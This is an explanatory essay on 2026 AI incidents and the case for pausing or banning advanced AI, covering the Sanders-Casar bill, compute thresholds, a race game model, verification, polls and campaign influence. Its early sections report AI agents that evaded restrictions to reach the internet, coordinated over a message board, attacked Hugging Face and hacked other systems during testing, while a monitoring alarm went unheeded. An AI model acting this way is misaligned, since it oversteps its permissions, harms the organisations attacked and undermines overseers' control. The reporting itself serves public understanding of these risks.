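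OpenAI also had much more specific signs. Its report gives this sequence:

- On 8 May an agent in training had a task that required the internet, which it could not use. It tried to get access anyway and failed.
- By 26 May other agents had succeeded. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a message board, and decided that the test could go on.
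- On 5 July staff found that someone had taken over a shared internal service, and shut it down.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

The alarm of 27 June gave the staff who investigated it a usable warning two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but also describes the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of events. Most parts of that combination had already appeared, even if the combination itself was rare.

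Warning signs look clearer in hindsight, and judging the staff on duty fairly would require knowing how many similar alarms they had rightly dismissed. The scale of the agents' cooperation probably surprised people. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without permission.

The GPT-4o update and Anthropic's breaches come closer to failure without warning, since nobody had identified the specific problems beforehand. But a test for flattery would probably have exposed the problem with the update, and a check of the network connection would have exposed the one behind the breaches. The failures came without warning because the tests the companies chose didn't cover these problems, which could have been foreseen.

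This weakens the claim that advanced AI fails in ways nobody could predict, but not necessarily the case for outside control. A company that continues despite a warning is no safer than one that had no warning, and campaigners could reasonably treat the summer of 2026 as evidence about companies as much as about models.

### What incident counts leave out

The public knows about most of the 2026 breaches only because companies searched their own records and decided to report what they found. Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, but the Australian government did not detect the Medicare breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without his company's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations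 worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents and was spending over $500,000 a day on the search. In Australia, the list had grown from one government website to at least five.

A rising count of incidents can mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies are looking harder for incidents. The count also depends on what is treated as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three of Anthropic's breaches in one entry in a public database of AI incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two companies' disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta has since reported that its models also hacked real systems during testing, but disclosures from three companies still do not show how often this happens.

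Anthropic's figures give a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate applies to hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, not to the products people use. A partial check could easily have missed the problem. A reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen runs would have had a 64 per cent chance of finding none of the six.

None of the seven events was a catastrophe. The victims lost credentials, code and some data, and had to repair their systems. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. The description is fair, but the prediction depends on whether later models leave such readable traces of what they are doing.

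The incidents provide little evidence about irreversible failures. But even though the attack on Hugging Face was recoverable, OpenAI's supervision did not end it. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Six days later, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the culprits.

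## Would a pause or a ban work?

In June 2026, OpenAI's own staff decided that a test could continue after an alarm. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to take such decisions away from the companies. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a pause with a ban and is more detailed than most campaigners' demands, so it is a good example for examining both.

### What the Act would do

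Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had broken into other organisations' systems.

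The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was not already released. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

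The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The sponsors' definition at first included systems that only match people, but by 23 September they had narrowed it to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", in the words of a press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system would also qualify if it could destroy or disempower humanity. Casar highlighted a further ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions.

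Someone who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could be forced to dissolve through a legal action the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Cerón Uribe said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Scholz considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

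Neither bill had become law by December 2026. Both had gone to committee, and bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends in early January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his bill in the new Congress. November's elections have changed its prospects, but President Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

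### Which models use 10^25 operations?

A model's training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training algorithm works out how to change the weights.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above it. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25, so the Act would cover it too. The older Senate bill 2938 sets its threshold at 10^26 and would cover none of the three.

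The count becomes a worse measure of capability every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Suppose that better methods halve the requirement each year. Matching a model that once took 2 × 10^25 operations would then take 10^25 after one year and 5 × 10^24 after two, which the Act would not cover. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, for example, saves computation by using only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Its maker reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests.

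The annual adjustment is meant to address this problem by letting the secretary lower the threshold as methods improve. But each reduction would extend the restrictions to smaller companies and eventually to universities, and the threshold would still not count computation used after training.

### A national law, a treaty or a promise?

The Act would stop American developers at once and commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls so that nobody else builds superintelligence first. PauseAI would rather start with a treaty and an international agency that decides when training can resume. No country would have to stop alone under this plan, but no developer would have to stop until governments agreed, and governments have failed for more than a decade to agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

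A conditional pause between companies needs neither a law nor a treaty, but if five companies each promise to stop when the other four stop, all five can keep their promises without ever stopping. The promises lead to a pause only if they come with a common date or trigger, and if one company refuses, the others are free to continue. Casar objects to relying on companies' own tolerance for risk at all, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

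### Would rivals carry on?

Trump argues that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States is well ahead of China. If he is right, an American pause would give up that lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement.

Roussel and colleagues used game theory to examine whether stopping is necessarily against a country's own interest. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, both sides lose *C*, which can be much larger than 1. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control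 and causes a catastrophe. A pausing state moves more slowly, but its victory is always safe.

The chance of winning depends on how far apart the states are and on *σ*, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When *σ* is small, a slight advantage in ability or speed nearly decides the race. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) × *L* − 1

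Here *r* is the racer's risk of catastrophe, 0.15, and *L* is the state's chance of losing if both sides choose the same policy. If the rival races, pausing is still better when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*) × (e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1) × *L* − 1

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with *σ* = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. The average payoffs to one state show why:

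| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

Racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If the harm from catastrophe only equals the benefit of victory, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and end up worse off than if both had paused. This is the situation critics of a pause have in mind. If the harm is set at 5, each state prefers to do what it expects the other to do, which Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world. If the harm is set at 10, each state pauses whatever the other does.

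The result can differ when one side is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides chose the same policy, and *C* is 3. The frontrunner should pause even if the laggard races, because it is likely to win anyway. But the laggard should then race, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If Trump is right about the American lead, then in this model the United States has a reason to slow down and China has a reason not to follow.

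The result depends heavily on what "pause" means. In the model, two pausing states still build superintelligence eventually, one of them wins, and nothing goes wrong. That fits a careful slowdown better than the Act's permanent ban, under which nobody wins. If a ban were worth as little to each state as losing a winner-takes-all race, cheating would remain attractive until the harm from a catastrophe reached about 5.7, instead of 1.6. The 15 per cent risk is also an assumption, drawn from surveys of researchers. Lowering it to 5 per cent raises the threshold for a mutual pause between equal states from 1.6 to 2.9.

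Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. Real states can change course after seeing what a rival does, more than two may take part, and leaders facing elections may not act in their country's long-term interest. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, but anyone can check the algebra, which disproves the claim that racing is always rational. Whether stopping is rational for a government depends on how bad it believes a catastrophe would be.

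The paper is too optimistic on that question. It argues that governments increasingly take loss of control seriously, citing President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the next month, and the safety institutes that followed. Trump has since called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In this model, a leader who thinks the winner's advantage is near its maximum and the harm from a catastrophe is near zero will race, whatever the true values are.

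### Could anyone check that a rival had stopped?

In the Trust world, each side needs some confidence that the other has really paused. For the two equal states in the model, if the loss from catastrophe is 5, pausing is the better choice when a state thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance that its rival is pausing too. If the loss is 2, it needs to be 79 per cent sure. Governments that fear catastrophe more could therefore accept weaker inspections.

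Inspectors would probably start with chips, because large training runs need so many of them. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. A site that size would be difficult to hide, because it draws something like 14 megawatts and few companies can make the chips. However, a government could claim that it was using the chips only to serve customers, not for training.

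Inspection gets harder as the compute threshold falls. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 1,000 of the same chips for 29 days, and a run of 10^23 needs 100, which fit in an ordinary office building. A group could also spread its chips over several sites. Better training methods make dangerous runs smaller, so they weaken a treaty as well as a national threshold.

To deal with this, researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would restrict some AI research as well as training. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks chips and verifies their use. Chips are easier to monitor than research, since a new training method may be a few pages of mathematics. The researchers think the treaty could hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but admit that further technical progress could undermine it and that the political will does not exist.

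Inspections could also backfire. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors take more risks when they know too much about each other's progress. A good inspection would therefore show whether a rival is training a large model, but not how capable its models are.

Verification only has to catch a large violation early enough for the other side to respond. With current training methods, that is plausible for training runs of 10^25 operations, but it would be much less plausible for a ban that had to last for decades.

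### What happens when a pause ends?

Chip factories would keep running during a pause in training, because people would still be using existing models. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. Without a pause, companies might double the size of their training runs each year and see what goes wrong at each step. After a three-year pause, their first run could be eight times as large as the last one before it. If better methods had also halved the computation needed each year, the jump would be equivalent to a 64-fold increase.

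This objection is serious for anyone who accepts the campaigners' argument, since sudden jumps give less warning than small steps. It applies most strongly to a pause with a fixed end, such as the six months that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, although six months would have left a much smaller backlog. Under the Act, the department would have to approve new systems after the pause, and it could let developers scale up in stages. OpenAI has proposed similar limits that rise as safety techniques improve. Investors might also buy fewer chips if companies could not use them to train larger models, which would make the jump smaller.

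The value of the time depends on what researchers do with it. Taken literally, the Act's pause on modifying and fine-tuning advanced systems would rule out many of the experiments that revealed emergent misalignment, and it would prevent companies from retraining a released model to repair a fault. Researchers could continue with smaller models, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's results the effect generally grew with model size. An exemption for safety research would help if the department could prevent companies from using it as a loophole.

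### What would people lose by waiting?

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls the proposed ban "a profound mistake". He argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he also hopes for medical breakthroughs. But Castro's argument is about more capable systems, which the bill would pause. Hospitals could keep the tools they have, while any treatment that only a more advanced model could discover would have to wait.

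We can make a rough comparison between the lives a pause would save and the lives it would lose. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and a pause delays this by one year. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 8,000. Someone who puts that chance at several per cent will consider this a small reduction, but someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible, or that a pause would only postpone the same risk, will conclude that the pause would lose a million lives for no benefit.

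A permanent ban is harder to justify on these terms because the loss would grow every year, while the reduction in risk could never exceed the risk itself. Anyone who thinks developers might one day make superintelligence safe therefore has a reason to prefer a pause with strict conditions.

### Who would hold the power?

Enforcing a halt requires authority over laboratories, chips and data centres, and a government could abuse that authority. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A pause could also protect the largest companies, because their released models would stay on the market while newcomers could not train models of the same size to compete with them.

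Sanders answers that a handful of technology executives already hold this power and write their own rules. He is right that doing nothing also concentrates power, but a federal department would not necessarily use it better. Its secretary would serve in the president's cabinet. An administration that wanted to race could staff the department quickly, issue weak rules and end the pause, while one that wanted a ban on all advanced AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant for years. Because the conditions for ending the pause concern the department's readiness, an unwilling president could meet them without making AI any safer. Outside audits and a published limit on acceptable risk would make this harder.

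### Can a law define superintelligence?

TechRadar points out that the ban would be hard to apply because computers have exceeded people at particular tasks for decades. Regulators would have to decide when a system surpasses people in enough areas to become illegal. The sponsors changed their wording from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" within three weeks, which suggests that the concept is unsettled. The clause about systems able to destroy humanity is clearer but no easier to apply, since nobody can safely test for that ability by having a system attempt it.

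Laws often use imprecise standards, such as "reasonable care", and leave regulators and courts to define them. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence makes such a challenge more likely. The department could reduce the problem by publishing tests for particular abilities. The precursor characteristics are a step in that direction, but "deceive humans" is too broad. Models have already deceived people in experiments, so a strict reading could prohibit systems far below superintelligence.

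Other bills in Congress are narrower than a general pause. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four co-sponsors in July 2026, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. Both bills' requirements would be easier to define and cheaper to comply with than a general pause. But officials can suspend work over an imminent risk only if they know about it, so this power would offer little protection against a failure that came without warning. It would suit a case like the June alarm at OpenAI if the company had to report it.

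## How widely are these concerns shared, and what else drives opposition to AI?

Most American voters support Sanders and Casar's bill when a pollster describes it to them. In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent were in favour, including 63 per cent of Republicans, and 25 per cent were against. Yet in a Quinnipiac poll that autumn that also offered the option of slowing down, only 30 per cent of Americans chose a pause.

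### How many people want a pause or a ban?

Polls already showed majorities for restraint in 2023. The research group Rethink Priorities found that year that 59 per cent of 2,407 American adults supported a public appeal about the dangers of AI. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, based on a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank.

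Later polls show how much the answers depend on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters polled on 10 and 11 June 2026 had to choose between pairs of policies. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 adults to rate each approach separately. The Quinnipiac figures come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

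| Poll | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
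| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose the Sanders and Casar proposal | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | Pause, slow down, continue at the present pace, or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% continue, 5% speed up |

The option AIPI calls a ban is a pause, because it would end once research proved the systems safe. About two-thirds of Americans would accept a halt if the alternative were to do nothing, but between a fifth and a third prefer one when they could have rules or a slower pace instead. The higher figure is relevant to a legislator voting yes or no on the bill, and the lower one to a campaigner who hopes the public will insist on a halt rather than accept those alternatives.

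Outright prohibition has less support. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64 per cent said developers should never build superhuman AI or should do so only after confirming it is safe and controllable, but only 30 per cent said never. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in an October 2026 study opposed companies building superintelligence. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

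### How the question shapes the answer

Bryson Gillette's respondents read a description of superhuman AI before giving their opinion. It listed abilities such as outmanoeuvring human organisations. Respondents were also told that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The description was reasonably balanced, but the result measures opinion after a short briefing that most voters have never had.

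People also tend to agree with what pollsters propose. In the same survey, 52 per cent of those who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Agree-or-disagree questions are especially prone to this. In AIPI's poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, which few people would argue against.

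In 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between the view that AI is the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use and the view that it is very different and threatens to harm humans and society. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that each view got 49 per cent. Among people who used generative AI every day, 71 per cent chose the first, compared with 35 per cent of those who never used it.

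Poll results on fear of extinction depend just as much on wording. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were worried that future AI systems might threaten human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from about the same time, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results can be right, since people can reasonably worry about a disaster they consider unlikely.

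Sponsors influence polls mainly by choosing what to ask. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) by TechNet, a technology industry group, surveyed 1,978 registered voters that November and found that 75 per cent supported "a single national AI development policy". AIPI reports that only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, while another 50 per cent would let states regulate only until Congress passes a law. Together, these groups make up 66 per cent who would eventually accept national rules, close to TechNet's figure, so the two polls conflict less than they appear to. The disagreement is over what should happen before Congress acts.

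Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. AIPI recruited volunteers from online panels and found that concern rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those 65 and over. The ABC poll used a panel that Ipsos recruits at random and found that people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, at 65 per cent. Both patterns might be real because the questions differed, but neither alone is a sound basis for a campaign strategy.

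The most consistent finding is that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held this view in February and 16 per cent were not sure. An AP-NORC poll in October put the share at 64 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults early in the year, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

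By international standards, Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. The median across the countries was 34 per cent. Because the question was about everyday use, the results are only weak evidence about support for a pause, but they are a reason not to treat American polls as world opinion.

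### Whom do people trust, and how much do they care?

In Quinnipiac's autumn poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people disagree about who should oversee AI. When Fox News put that question to 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, the industry itself came first with 28 per cent, just ahead of state governments and Congress. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 23 per cent trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25 per cent trusted Republicans more, while most people trusted neither party or did not know.

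AI was also a low priority for a long time. In January it ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey of 8,559 people (Blue Rose Research, 2026), although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026) reported an NBC poll from March in which 57 per cent of registered voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. In NBC's exit poll for the midterm elections that November, cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Opinion probably hardened over the year, but NBC asked different questions of different groups, so the size of the change is uncertain.

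In the same exit poll, which let voters call every listed issue important, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House. This was the lowest share for any of the five issues, far below government corruption at 90 per cent and the cost of living at 89 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

The question also combined AI with data centres, so someone concerned only about her electricity bill would have counted towards the 56 per cent. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the same figures as a measure of concern about data centres alone, and also reports that 76 per cent would oppose a new one in their community.

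### Objections that would remain if AI never failed

The fear of losing jobs to AI would remain even if AI systems always did exactly what their makers intended, because companies replace workers with AI when it works well enough. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 71 per cent of 4,446 adults surveyed in August 2025 were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. When asked to choose, voters leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

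Artists object that companies trained their models on copyrighted work without permission and now sell a substitute for it. A more reliable image generator would only make the artists' position worse. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99 per cent of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85 per cent refused to use it at all.

Some opposition concerns AI's use of electricity and water. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent of respondents worried about the power AI needs. Luccioni and LaCroix describe how operators avoid waiting years for a grid connection by installing fossil-fuel generators on site. At xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, pollution from gas turbines led to local protests and legal action.

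Objections to the use of AI in war and surveillance can also grow as the technology improves. For example, a camera network that identifies every marcher correctly is more threatening to a protester than one that makes mistakes. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48 per cent said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, twice as many as would allow it.

Religious critics base their concerns on human dignity. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that treats it as a product of human intelligence and warns against regarding it as a person or an idol. When Leo XIV became pope that May, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended workers, and that AI was part of a new industrial revolution. In May 2026 he addressed AI in an encyclical, one of the most authoritative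 forms of papal teaching. Most of these concerns would apply even if AI worked perfectly. *Antiqua et Nova* comes closest to the campaigners' argument when it warns that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity.

Concerns about children's safety are only partly about chatbot failures. Some parents want children to spend less time with chatbots even if the chatbots work as intended, and two-thirds of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companions would replace human relationships. Other parents blame a chatbot's failure. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had taken his own life, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility, but it acknowledged that month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had found a similar problem with Bing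 two years earlier.

### How much of the backlash is about unexpected failure?

No major poll seems to have asked people whether they fear failures that tests would miss. Responses to the closest questions are mixed. In the CBS poll, most people worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent rated the risk of AI hacking secure computer systems as high, more than for any other risk. They could have been thinking of a criminal using a chatbot or of a repeat of the attack on Hugging Face.

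In August 2026 researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres and let those who opposed them explain why in their own words, which avoids suggesting answers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and not all of those had safety in mind. People can oppose a data centre because of its noise, for example, without having a view on superintelligence.

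AIPI's results suggest that concern about AI itself drives part of the opposition to data centres. 57 per cent of respondents preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no rules for its AI systems. Support for a ban fell to 38 per cent when the AI had to meet safety and other standards, although the centre's noise and water use would have been the same. But the standards also included worker retraining, so concern about jobs may explain some of the drop. The question also reminded respondents of AI risks they might not have thought of themselves.

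CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres. The cause could run in either direction, since a dispute over a building site may also turn people against AI.

### One coalition or several?

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes six factions in AI politics. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which published the guide, and she updated it three days after the midterms. The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and opposes most regulation. The AI Safety faction fears catastrophe and wants binding rules for the leading developers. AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI. MAGA Populists are Trump-aligned voters and politicians who distrust the big technology companies. The other two are AI Ethics, which has influence but spends nothing on elections, and the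 Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills.

This classification describes organisations and their funding better than it describes public opinion. A mother worried about chatbots or a Catholic worried about human dignity has no obvious place in it, and neither do the groups that want to halt AI development. Those groups would fit best under AI Safety, but Gage identifies Anthropic as that faction's main source of campaign money, and activists have gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. The factions also overlap, since one of the populist groups takes money from employees of AI companies.

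The first argument for a broad coalition is that it brings in more people. PauseAI UK needed Pull the Plug's help to fill a street. By contrast, 65 per cent of Americans in the August survey opposed a data centre in their community, including 52 per cent of Republicans. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres "a convenient proxy" for wider debates about the economy and the future. They also give people something nearby to object to, unlike warnings about superintelligence. Allies can support the same law for different reasons. A parent, an illustrator and a PauseAI volunteer could all want companies to submit to outside audits and pay for the harm they cause.

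Luccioni and LaCroix, like the critics of the 2023 pause letter, argue that talk of uncontrollable future machines draws attention away from present harms involving wages, data ownership and electricity. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that it doesn't have this effect on ordinary readers, but a movement still has to decide which demands to put first.

For those who want a pause, the greater risk is that their allies would settle for less. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fears of losing their jobs and livelihoods, rising energy prices and "corruption" by the industry. His list did not include loss of control, although his group campaigns on it. A company could address several of those complaints by paying for grid upgrades and retraining workers, and still keep training larger models.

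A coalition is likely to be strongest where its members' demands overlap, and polls suggest that they overlap on standards and testing. In AIPI's survey, 71 per cent supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13 per cent opposed them. PauseAI can find many allies for that demand, but it argues that a system can pass such tests and still fail.

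## How have the campaigns affected laws and elections?

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models since 2025, and in November 2026 several politicians who want stricter rules for AI won seats in Congress. Campaigners can cite both as evidence of their influence, but the campaigns may not have caused either. Governments also act because a company asked them to or a scandal forced them to, and candidates win for reasons unrelated to AI.

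Good evidence that a group influenced a decision would have four parts:

1. The group made its demand before the decision.
2. It was in contact with the people who decided.
3. The result contains what the group demanded.
4. No other explanation fits as well.

A case is strong if it meets all four conditions. It is partial if the result contains the demand but something other than the campaign explains the result about as well. It is weak if the result lacks the demand, or if nobody has shown a link between the group and the people who decided.

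| Case | Demand first? | Contact? | Demand in the result? | Other good explanation? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and the Bletchley summit | Yes | Some | No | – | Weak |
| Extinction statement and the Bletchley summit | Yes | Yes, through executives | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| ControlAI and British law | Yes | Yes | No | – | Weak |
| California SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | No, vetoed | – | Weak |
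| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on reporting | No | Strong |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, on reporting | Yes, California's law | Partial |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, earlier state laws | Weak |
| Senate vote on preemption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, larger allies | Partial |

### Britain: a summit but no bill

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. Six days later all three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and on 7 June Sunak's government announced a summit on AI safety. The summit's declaration, issued at Bletchley Park in November, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Britain also set up an institute to test frontier models.

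The statement called only for governments to treat the risk as a priority, and for a while they did. But the statement may not have been the reason, since the executives could already make their case to Sunak in person, and he had his own reasons for wanting Britain to lead on a fast-growing technology. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter had less success. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if AI labs did not pause quickly, but the declaration did not include one.

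ControlAI took its own statement on extinction risk to legislators, and more than 100 MPs and peers had backed its campaign by December 2025. Labour's 2024 election manifesto had already promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill on frontier models. The government largely decides which bills Parliament has time for, and backbench MPs and peers who sign a statement cannot change that. Their signatures may still matter if a bill ever reaches a vote.
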